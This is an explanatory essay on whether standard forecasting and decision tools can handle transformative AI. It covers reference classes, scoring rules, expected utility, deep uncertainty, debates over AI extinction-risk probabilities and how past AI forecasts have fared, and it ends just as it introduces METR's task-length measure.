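# Whether reasoning about transformative AI needs different mathematics or models from standard forecasting and decision analysis

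## What do standard forecasting and decision analysis assume?

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Governments, companies and charitable funders already have to decide how much to spend on preparing for it. Most of them look up how often similar things have happened, extend trends, assign probabilities to outcomes and weigh expected costs against expected benefits. Some researchers think these standard methods fail for transformative AI. Others think the methods are sound but people have used the wrong inputs. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the methods do and the conditions under which they work.

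### Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it by its historical effect. Because that definition leaves a lot to judgement, he also listed three developments that would probably qualify. AI systems might become able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that transforms the world. They might become able to do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of world wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Or a technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition.

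Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by a system's abilities, regardless of its effect on the world. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Transformative AI and AGI could each arrive without the other. A system that only designed and interpreted experiments might transform the world while lacking many human abilities, and an AGI might remain in a laboratory for years before it changed an economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, though they doubt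 that software will spread so slowly.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes from the Black Death and both world wars. The definition is still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has made clear what would count as "comparable". Some economists have avoided the problem by redefining the term. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses it to mean AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans, which is a much stricter test than Karnofsky's and much closer to AGI.

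### Base rates and trends

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes forecasting from a reference class in three steps. The forecaster first finds a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, then works out the distribution of their results, and finally places the new project in that distribution.

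Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped to write a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall comparable teams. About 40 percent had given up, and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. Comparing a project with similar ones corrects the optimism that comes from focusing on its details.

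Choosing the reference class is the method's weak step. According to *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021), Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave no rule for choosing one beyond using similar cases. Flyvbjerg concedes that the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies and that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes.

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity from its own past values. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a version that includes an estimate of the forecast error. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year y changes by a constant drift μ, negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes and predicts y + μτ for the date τ years ahead. The shocks over those τ years add K²τ to the variance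 of the forecast error. The error in the estimate of μ is multiplied by τ, which adds another K²τ²/m. The total variance is K²(τ + τ²/m). With twenty past yearly changes, the typical error is about 2.5K at five years ahead and 6.3K at twenty.

Farmer and Lafond tested this method of forecasting costs on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates. Once they allowed for some persistence in the shocks, the forecast errors matched the theory well enough for them to estimate probabilities for a single technology. They gave roughly a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The method worked even though trends in their data sometimes broke. But their key assumption is that every technology follows the same kind of random process, each with its own drift and volatility, and they tested only unit costs. Their result therefore supports forecasts of the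 price of computing more strongly than forecasts of its effects on society.

### Calibration and scoring rules

Forecasters can test their probabilities by checking their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events a forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% should occur. But calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

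Scoring rules measure both qualities at once. The best known, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast p and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but announces p should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q, so forecasters get their best expected score only by announcing the chance they believe.

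All of this requires events whose outcomes are already known, preferably many of them. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. A probability for 2045 can't be scored in 2026, and a good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead may or may not carry over to such long-range forecasts.

### From forecast to decision

Suppose a town can build a flood wall for $2 million. Over the wall's lifetime there is a 10% chance of a severe flood, which would do $30 million of damage without the wall and none with it.

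| Cost in $ million | Severe flood (10%) | No severe flood (90%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 30 | 0 | 3 |

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of a flood that would cause 30 units of damage, and a barrier that would prevent the damage costs 2 units. Without the barrier, the expected loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3 units, which is more than the barrier costs, so the town should build it. If the chance of a flood were below 2/30, or about 6.7%, the town should not build it.

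Expected utility replaces money with a measure of how much each outcome matters. Suppose the town has $40 million in all and its utility is the logarithm of what it has left. Losing $30 million then reduces its utility about 27 times as much as losing $2 million, though the sum is only 15 times as large. The break-even chance of a flood drops to about 3.7%. At a flood risk of 5%, building therefore raises the town's expected utility even though it lowers its expected wealth.

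In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. First, the person can compare any two gambles. Second, if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Third, their preference between two gambles stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. Fourth, they treat no outcome as so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, would outweigh everything else. Much of the later argument over mathematics is about whether a sensible person has to accept all four conditions.

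Cost-benefit analysis is the applied branch of decision analysis. It turns consequences into money, using market prices where they exist and people's willingness to pay where they don't, and discounts later sums to compare them with present ones. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, explains how this works for deaths. If people will each pay $5,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the implied "value of a statistical life" is a thousand times that, or $5 million. This figure is useful for deciding whether to build a road barrier, but it doesn't imply that anyone would accept certain death for $5 million.

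### What the toolkit needs

The flood calculation works because several things are true in the background, and it is worth dragging them into the open.

The table has to list every outcome that matters. If the wall might collapse and drown people who moved behind it because they felt safe, the sum above is wrong, and estimating the 10% more carefully won't correct it.

The calculation requires a probability for each outcome. The town gets its figure from river records, or from experts if there are no records.

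Standard decision analysis assumes that every outcome has a finite value and that the probability-weighted sum of those values is also finite. Any chance of an infinite loss would make an action's expected value negative infinity, so two actions that both risked it would rank equally, even if one made the loss much less likely. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the sum may not converge even when each value is finite.

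The process behind the data must be stable or change in a way that the forecaster can model. River records from before a dam was built are little help in predicting floods after it. A forecast can also depend heavily on which period the data cover. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky compares two centuries of world economic growth at a few percent a year with a projection fitted to a much longer record, over which growth has mostly sped up. In that projection, growth becomes explosive (usually defined as above 30% a year) between 2043 and 2065.

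Finally, cost-benefit analysis assumes that changes are small enough to value at today's prices. One flood wall doesn't change the price of cement, but a programme that used half the world's cement would, so today's price would be a poor guide to its cost. According to the Treasury lecture, the standard tools of economics suit marginal changes and outcomes that people can compare within a familiar range. Discounting has a similar problem over long periods. At a discount rate of 5% a year, according to the lecture, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people now alive.

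Extrapolation assumes stable data, and cost-benefit analysis assumes small changes. Expected utility theory assumes neither, so showing that one of these assumptions fails does not refute it.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Knight (1921) made an influential objection to the need for probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, he proposed the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases where they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

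In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight tried to explain profit. He borrowed the example of a champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting and treats the loss as another cost. An insurer can do much the same with fires if it covers enough buildings, even though no one can say whether a particular building will burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such group of cases to consult and must rely on an estimate and a feeling about how good that estimate is.

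Knight nonetheless gives only partial support to anyone who wants to give up probabilities. He thought his distinction was one of degree, since nothing is wholly unique. He also thought that people facing a single isolated decision turn their opinion into a fraction anyway and act on it like any other probability, so the distinction makes no difference to what they do. Transformative AI might look like such a case. But he set apart occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement, and these are closer to what today's critics have in mind.

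"Deep uncertainty" is a later and wider idea than Knight's uncertainty, which concerns only the probabilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, apply the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Including disagreement matters in politics, because Lempert and colleagues expect each side in a long-term dispute to pick the probabilities that favour its own policy. They grant that decision analysis is the only logically consistent way to choose when its assumptions hold, but argue that those assumptions do not hold over many decades.

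The usual reply is that some number is better than none. In a lecture, Leigh accepts that Knightian uncertainty makes expected value harder to apply to human extinction, but warns that dropping cost-benefit analysis would mean losing a disciplined way to account for the size of the loss. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, is more doubtful, and calls it a strong and sometimes controversial assumption that probability distributions can express uncertainty.

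### Three different claims

People who say that transformative AI needs "new tools" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. The flood wall example helps to distinguish them.

One resident says that the climate has changed and the chance of a flood is now 20%. The resident is asking for a new model assumption to replace the 10%, with every formula kept the same. Adding a missing relationship to a model also counts as changing its assumptions. When economists attacked World3, the 1970s computer model behind the *Limits to Growth* study, they objected that it had no prices to make people economise on scarce resources, but they did not object to its mathematics. Much of the dispute about transformative AI also appears to be about assumptions. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the growth models and finds their forecasts of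 output "radically assumption-sensitive". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the disagreement between believers and sceptics largely to beliefs about the time frame and trajectory of technological change.

A second resident says that the evidence supports anything from 2% to 20% and favours no figure in that range. This belief requires new mathematics because it isn't a single probability. The expected damage runs from $0.6 million to $6 million, and because the wall's $2 million price falls inside that range, the ordinary rule can't rank the two actions.

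A third resident, who defends no theory of probability, says the council will never agree on a figure and should look for a design that does tolerably well across every flood anyone can plausibly model. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues for new decision procedures of this sort, saying that methods built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Sarma and colleagues likewise want planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise around a point estimate.

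The claims overlap because new mathematics tends to bring a new procedure with it. For example, someone who adopts a range of probabilities needs a new rule for choosing. But a new procedure doesn't require new mathematics, since a council can plan for many floods without changing probability theory.

Critics say that transformative AI breaks every one of the toolkit's requirements, though few of them press all the charges:

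- **A probability for each outcome:** there is no reference class for an event without precedent, so any number is arbitrary.
- **A complete list of outcomes:** the outcomes that matter most may be ones that nobody has yet thought of.
- **Finite values:** if extreme outcomes become rare too slowly as they grow more extreme, the expected loss may have no limit.
- **A stable process:** AI that speeds up AI research would alter the very process that produced the trend.
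- **Small changes:** machines that did most human work would shift wages and prices so far that today's could not measure the result.

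## Can a probability be justified for an event with no precedent?

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, cites a large survey in which AI researchers' estimates of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, ranged from 0% to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on any of these estimates because nobody can justify them. They largely accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't object to academics or companies making such forecasts. A forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic by citing past cases, deriving the figure from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for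 AI.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Deciding who counts as similar takes judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, yet a forecaster could also have classed it as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. Human extinction from AI has much less in common with any recorded event. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

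Philosophers call this the reference class problem: an event's probability can change with how one classifies the event. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, and not just the frequency interpretation it is often associated with. If so, calling a number subjective doesn't avoid the problem. But the problem alone can't disqualify AI estimates, because car insurance has it too, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the difference is one of degree. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many simultaneous predictions but can't solve it for an individual one.

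A good theory can justify a probability for an event with no precedent. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. Data from nuclear tests, combined with some physics, show roughly how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Together these give a defensible probability of a catastrophic impact. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of forecasts of the computing power that AGI would need. They assume that a machine needs about as many computations as a human brain, and they also depend on assumptions about what that number is. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions far weaker than the asteroid ones, and the forecasts don't address loss of control.

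A reader commenting on their essay adds that the asteroid figure leaves out anything people might do to deflect an asteroid, so it measures the danger that a deflection programme would reduce. AI has no such baseline, the reader argues, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the milder view that a single extinction probability can be informative if the forecaster states the time horizon, the deployment assumptions, the evidence and exactly what counts as the outcome.

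That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise in which a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times as large as a low estimate from the experienced forecasters. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation. A careful forecaster also has to allow for the chance that their whole way of thinking about the problem is wrong, and no model can estimate that chance.

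Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much an estimate can depend on how unknown safeguards are counted. Suppose humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works, and each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed. The chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Adding a fifth safeguard for "anything we haven't thought of", also at 50%, halves that to about 3.1%. But if that category contains four separate safeguards, each at 50%, the chance falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the unknown category a number, or even a range.

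Agreement between forecasters wouldn't prove that their probability is right. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers vary far less than the researchers' do, but the models were trained on largely the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence for the figure.

### What governments owe citizens

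Narayanan and Kapoor's next argument is political. Unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, a government that restricts its citizens owes them an explanation, because in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a limit on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a limit deprives people and companies of some of the models' benefits, and a forecaster's intuitive estimate of 10% is a poor justification to give them.

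This argument would hold even if the 10% were correct, so it concerns how governments should decide, not the mathematics. It also applies only to coercion. A government could fund safety research based on a contested estimate without limiting anyone's freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor support such funding. The principle, as they state it, also does not entitle people who never agreed to live with the risk to an explanation, though they might want one. In their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that precautionary restrictions are sometimes warranted but call for a stronger justification, especially where a less restrictive policy would be enough.

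### Would a track record help?

Forecasters who can't explain a probability may still point to their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always states them, while G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F, who is better by construction, to have a 95% chance of the better score.

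Their answer is about a hundred million under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. They conclude that systematic overestimation of very unlikely risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

The figures are so large because F's expected advantage is tiny compared with the effect of luck on individual scores. F and G use different rules only for events whose true probability is below G's floor ε, here 0.01, and these are a fraction ε of all events. Averaged over all events, F's expected advantage per forecast is about ε²/4 on the logarithmic score, or 0.000025, and ε³/3 on the Brier score. The number of forecasts needed to detect an advantage d when the noise has variance v is proportional to v/d². If v is constant (Narayanan and Kapoor put it at about 0.1), that number grows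 as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives their figures of a hundred million and a trillion forecasts. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and including the constant factors raises them to about two billion and two trillion.

But most of that noise exists only because F and G are answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, they get identical scores on 99% of them, and the luck on those questions cancels out. The relevant variance is now that of the difference between their scores. On the logarithmic score it is only about ε²/4, which happens to equal the average advantage. For F to be ahead with 95% probability after N questions, F's expected lead must be about 1.645 times its standard deviation:

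N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4), so N = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000.

On the Brier score the variance is about ε⁴/3, and the same steps give 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 81,000.

| Scoring rule | Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100 million | about 108,000 |
| Brier | about 1 trillion | about 81,000 |

The new figures are approximate because the calculation uses only the largest terms and treats the total lead as following a bell curve. The second assumption is doubtful because so few of the events that matter happen. Of 108,000 questions, about 1,080 have a true probability below 1%, averaging 0.5%. About five of those events therefore occur, whereas G's forecasts imply about eleven.

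An evaluator could therefore discard the other 107,000 questions and learn just as much from the 1,080, provided the evaluator picks them by what the forecasters said beforehand. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that evaluators who look only at cases where something extreme happened reward forecasters for exaggerating.

Larger errors can be detected with fewer forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance of none occurring would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 non-events would be good evidence of overestimation. If the true chance were instead 1% and the forecaster said one in a million, there would be a 95% chance that at least one event would occur, which would be good evidence of underestimation.

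Earthquake researchers routinely make comparisons like this. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates how often different scores would distinguish between rival forecasts of 1-in-1,000 events when the forecasts are scored on the same 2,000 to 20,000 cases.

So "undetectable" is too strong. An evaluator can in principle find out whether someone habitually overestimates small risks, but can't find 300 independent, settled questions that resemble human extinction from AI. Even if a forecaster proved excellent on rare earthquakes, whether that skill carries over to AI would be the reference class problem again. That part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case still holds, and it doesn't depend on the trillion figure.

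Scoring can also fail to show who forecasts rare events well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) imagines a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips gets a Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events who does somewhat better on the coin flips gets about 0.1, and lower is better. Scoring the rare questions separately would fix this. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes a mathematical limit that has no such easy fix. No scoring rule that rewards honesty can reliably tell the true distribution from one that gets the extremes wrong. That result concerns forecasts of a whole distribution, such as the number of deaths in a disaster, so it doesn't apply to a yes-or-no question about extinction.

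### Reference classes for superhuman AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff accepts that superhuman AGI has no precedent but builds reference classes for it anyway. One is the arrival of a more capable species. About 67% of the genera of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. The average is about 17% across the four genera of great apes, because as far as he knows the three besides ours didn't cause any extinctions, and 0.9% across all 72 genera of primates.

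Another class consists of threats that people have said could end humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons. Their weighted average probability of doing so is about 0.005% over fifty years. A third class consists of inventions that looked threatening. None has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. With his Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the next invention has a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of causing extinction after n that didn't. Eighty-one such inventions would give 0.61%, the bottom of his range for this class. The top is 6.3%.

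Freitas-Groff's prior, or starting estimate, for human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. The arithmetic mean, which the largest values dominate, is about 4%, while the geometric mean, which very small values pull down, is about 0.03%. The choice of average alone changes the answer by a factor of more than 100, about as much as the disagreement between forecasters that Narayanan and Kapoor complain about.

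Forecasters must also decide which reference classes to admit. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* gives two that sound equally natural. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a base rate near 0%. About a dozen times, by his count, a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which suggests nearly 100%. Critics call trading competing classes like this "reference class tennis".

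Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. He calls the work rough and full of judgement calls. It doesn't produce a number that a government could defend to a citizen who objects, but it does count against the claim that past cases are uninformative. A forecaster who says 90%, or one in a billion, now has to explain why so many comparisons give different estimates.

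### The case for stating a number

Alexander also defends probabilities for one-off events in general, arguing in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that a percentage is a clearer way of saying "unlikely" and doesn't imply any particular amount of evidence. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin that someone suspects is biased in an unknown direction. He points out that good forecasters' numbers have proved useful on questions such as whether a president will be impeached. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him about unique events but disagree about the track record, because the successes he cites are in areas where the outcome is known fairly soon.

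Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to their essay. She argues that numbers let people compare beliefs and see how evidence would change them. In her example, a sceptic puts extinction from AI at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would go up to one in a thousand, while the worrier, who gives it an 80% chance, would go up only to 10.2%.

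The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. If the sceptic gives the attack a 1% chance, and would put the probability of extinction at one in a thousand after it happened, then the sceptic's current probability of extinction must be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is ten times the sceptic's stated estimate. The error helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only promised to be "much more worried".

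Consistent numbers can still be wrong. Hickman's best evidence that they can be informative is a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, while published commentary was divided, and Russia invaded on 24 February. She also thinks people should trust forecasters less if AI progress keeps surprising them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for much the same reason, though they warn that a milestone precise enough to score may be too narrow to matter. The dispute is over whether success on those questions is any evidence that forecasts of extinction are informative.

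### Does the argument undermine low estimates too?

Critics add that a decision can imply a probability even when the decision-maker refuses to name one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 1%. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is treating the chance as lower than 1%.

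Narayanan and Kapoor can respond in two ways. They can decline to choose by expected value, and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the essay's main assumptions prove false. They can also deny that the rule would reduce the risk, because they think confining powerful AI to a few developers might make catastrophe more likely. If that is right, even a very high probability of catastrophe wouldn't justify doing so. But this is another forecast about an unprecedented situation. A commenter on the 2024 essay asked how they could call forecasts unreliable and also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They need to support that claim with the same kind of evidence they ask of everyone else.

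Their three objections apply equally to confident low estimates. No reference class establishes a risk of 0.01%, no theory implies it and no track record supports it. They say that if they had to trust anyone's figures, they would trust the experienced forecasters' low estimates over the AI experts', but they warn that even the low estimates may be vast overestimates. By their own reasoning, those estimates could just as well be vast underestimates. Their preference for the forecasters also looks weaker since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on questions settled by mid-2025.

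Narayanan and Kapoor offer reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who fear AI may be more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, which may lead unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. The Brier score has nearly the opposite fault. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a true chance of 10%. A forecast of 0% scores better on average than one of 25% because it is closer to 10%, even though it rules out something that happens one time in ten.

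Ignorance doesn't justify a low probability either. Alexander calls it a fallacy to argue that because nobody knows what AI will do, it will be fine. He also rejects the argument that extinction is unlikely because it is one of a hundred imaginable outcomes, since anyone can shrink its share by inventing more. His own rule, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it 50%, has a similar weakness, because it depends on dividing the possibilities into exactly two. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* traces the disagreement to what each side treats as the default. Doubt about the details is reassuring if AI will go well unless something specific goes wrong, but alarming if it will go badly unless people solve a hard problem first.

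Chappell suggests in *X-Risk Agnosticism* that people who don't know which view to trust should spread their belief across several. Someone who gives a 5% weight to views that put the risk at 10%, and assumes no risk on all the others, ends up at 0.5%. Chappell leans towards about 1% for existential catastrophe from all causes this century, and admits that such figures are made up. The weights need justifying as much as any other probability. But a person would have to be almost certain that every alarming view is wrong to end up below one in a million, which is roughly where he thinks society could stop investing in the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't support that much confidence.

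They deliberately leave possible underestimates out of their essay because, they argue, advocates use high estimates to justify restrictions and so carry the burden of proof. This principle is about liberty and doesn't make low estimates more accurate. A minister who accepts it can reject a 10% estimate as grounds for banning open models, but can't use a 0.01% estimate to justify ending funding for research into the risk.

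## How well have ordinary forecasting methods predicted AI so far?

Nobody can score forecasts of transformative AI yet, but many forecasts of AI progress have reached their target dates since 2022. They came from individual judgement, surveys of researchers and extending trends. Most predicted slower progress than actually occurred. This record can show where the methods go wrong, but it can't settle how likely extinction is.

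### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. It rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuading one another, but the two groups hardly converged. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

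By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve on four tests:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
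| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but the four surprises are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because they all depended on the same improvement in language models. If the outcomes were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. If they were bound to happen together, the ratio would be between 2 and 4. Neither group did well. The chance of all four outcomes can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and at most 8.6% on the experts'.

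The participants also stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their forecasts could not reflect later evidence. Live Science reports that in 2024 two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal, though people had to translate the problems for them and the computing took days.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So their misses on AI don't come from a general habit of underrating technology.

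Over all 38 questions, both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, and neither clearly beat the other. But the typical individual failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. These results give only limited support to trend extrapolation because, as the Forecasting Research Institute explains, many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on both.

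### Surveys and panels of experts

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from Katja Grace and colleagues, who published their 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. Sarma and colleagues, who report this shift, add that the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The expected wait therefore fell from 38 years to 24 for machine intelligence, and from 142 years to 93 for full automation.

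The 69-year gap between the two medians is harder to explain than the shift. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close together. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. More likely, researchers answer differently when they picture jobs instead of tasks. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, which makes 2047 a poor date to plan around. Wording doesn't explain the 13-year shift, though, because Grace and colleagues repeated their question from one year to the next.

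The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, who answer new questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, also from the institute, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. The heads of the leading AI companies expect faster progress than the panel does. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) puts their predictions of human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of the panel's questions are still open, but one, about mathematics, was settled early.

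### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

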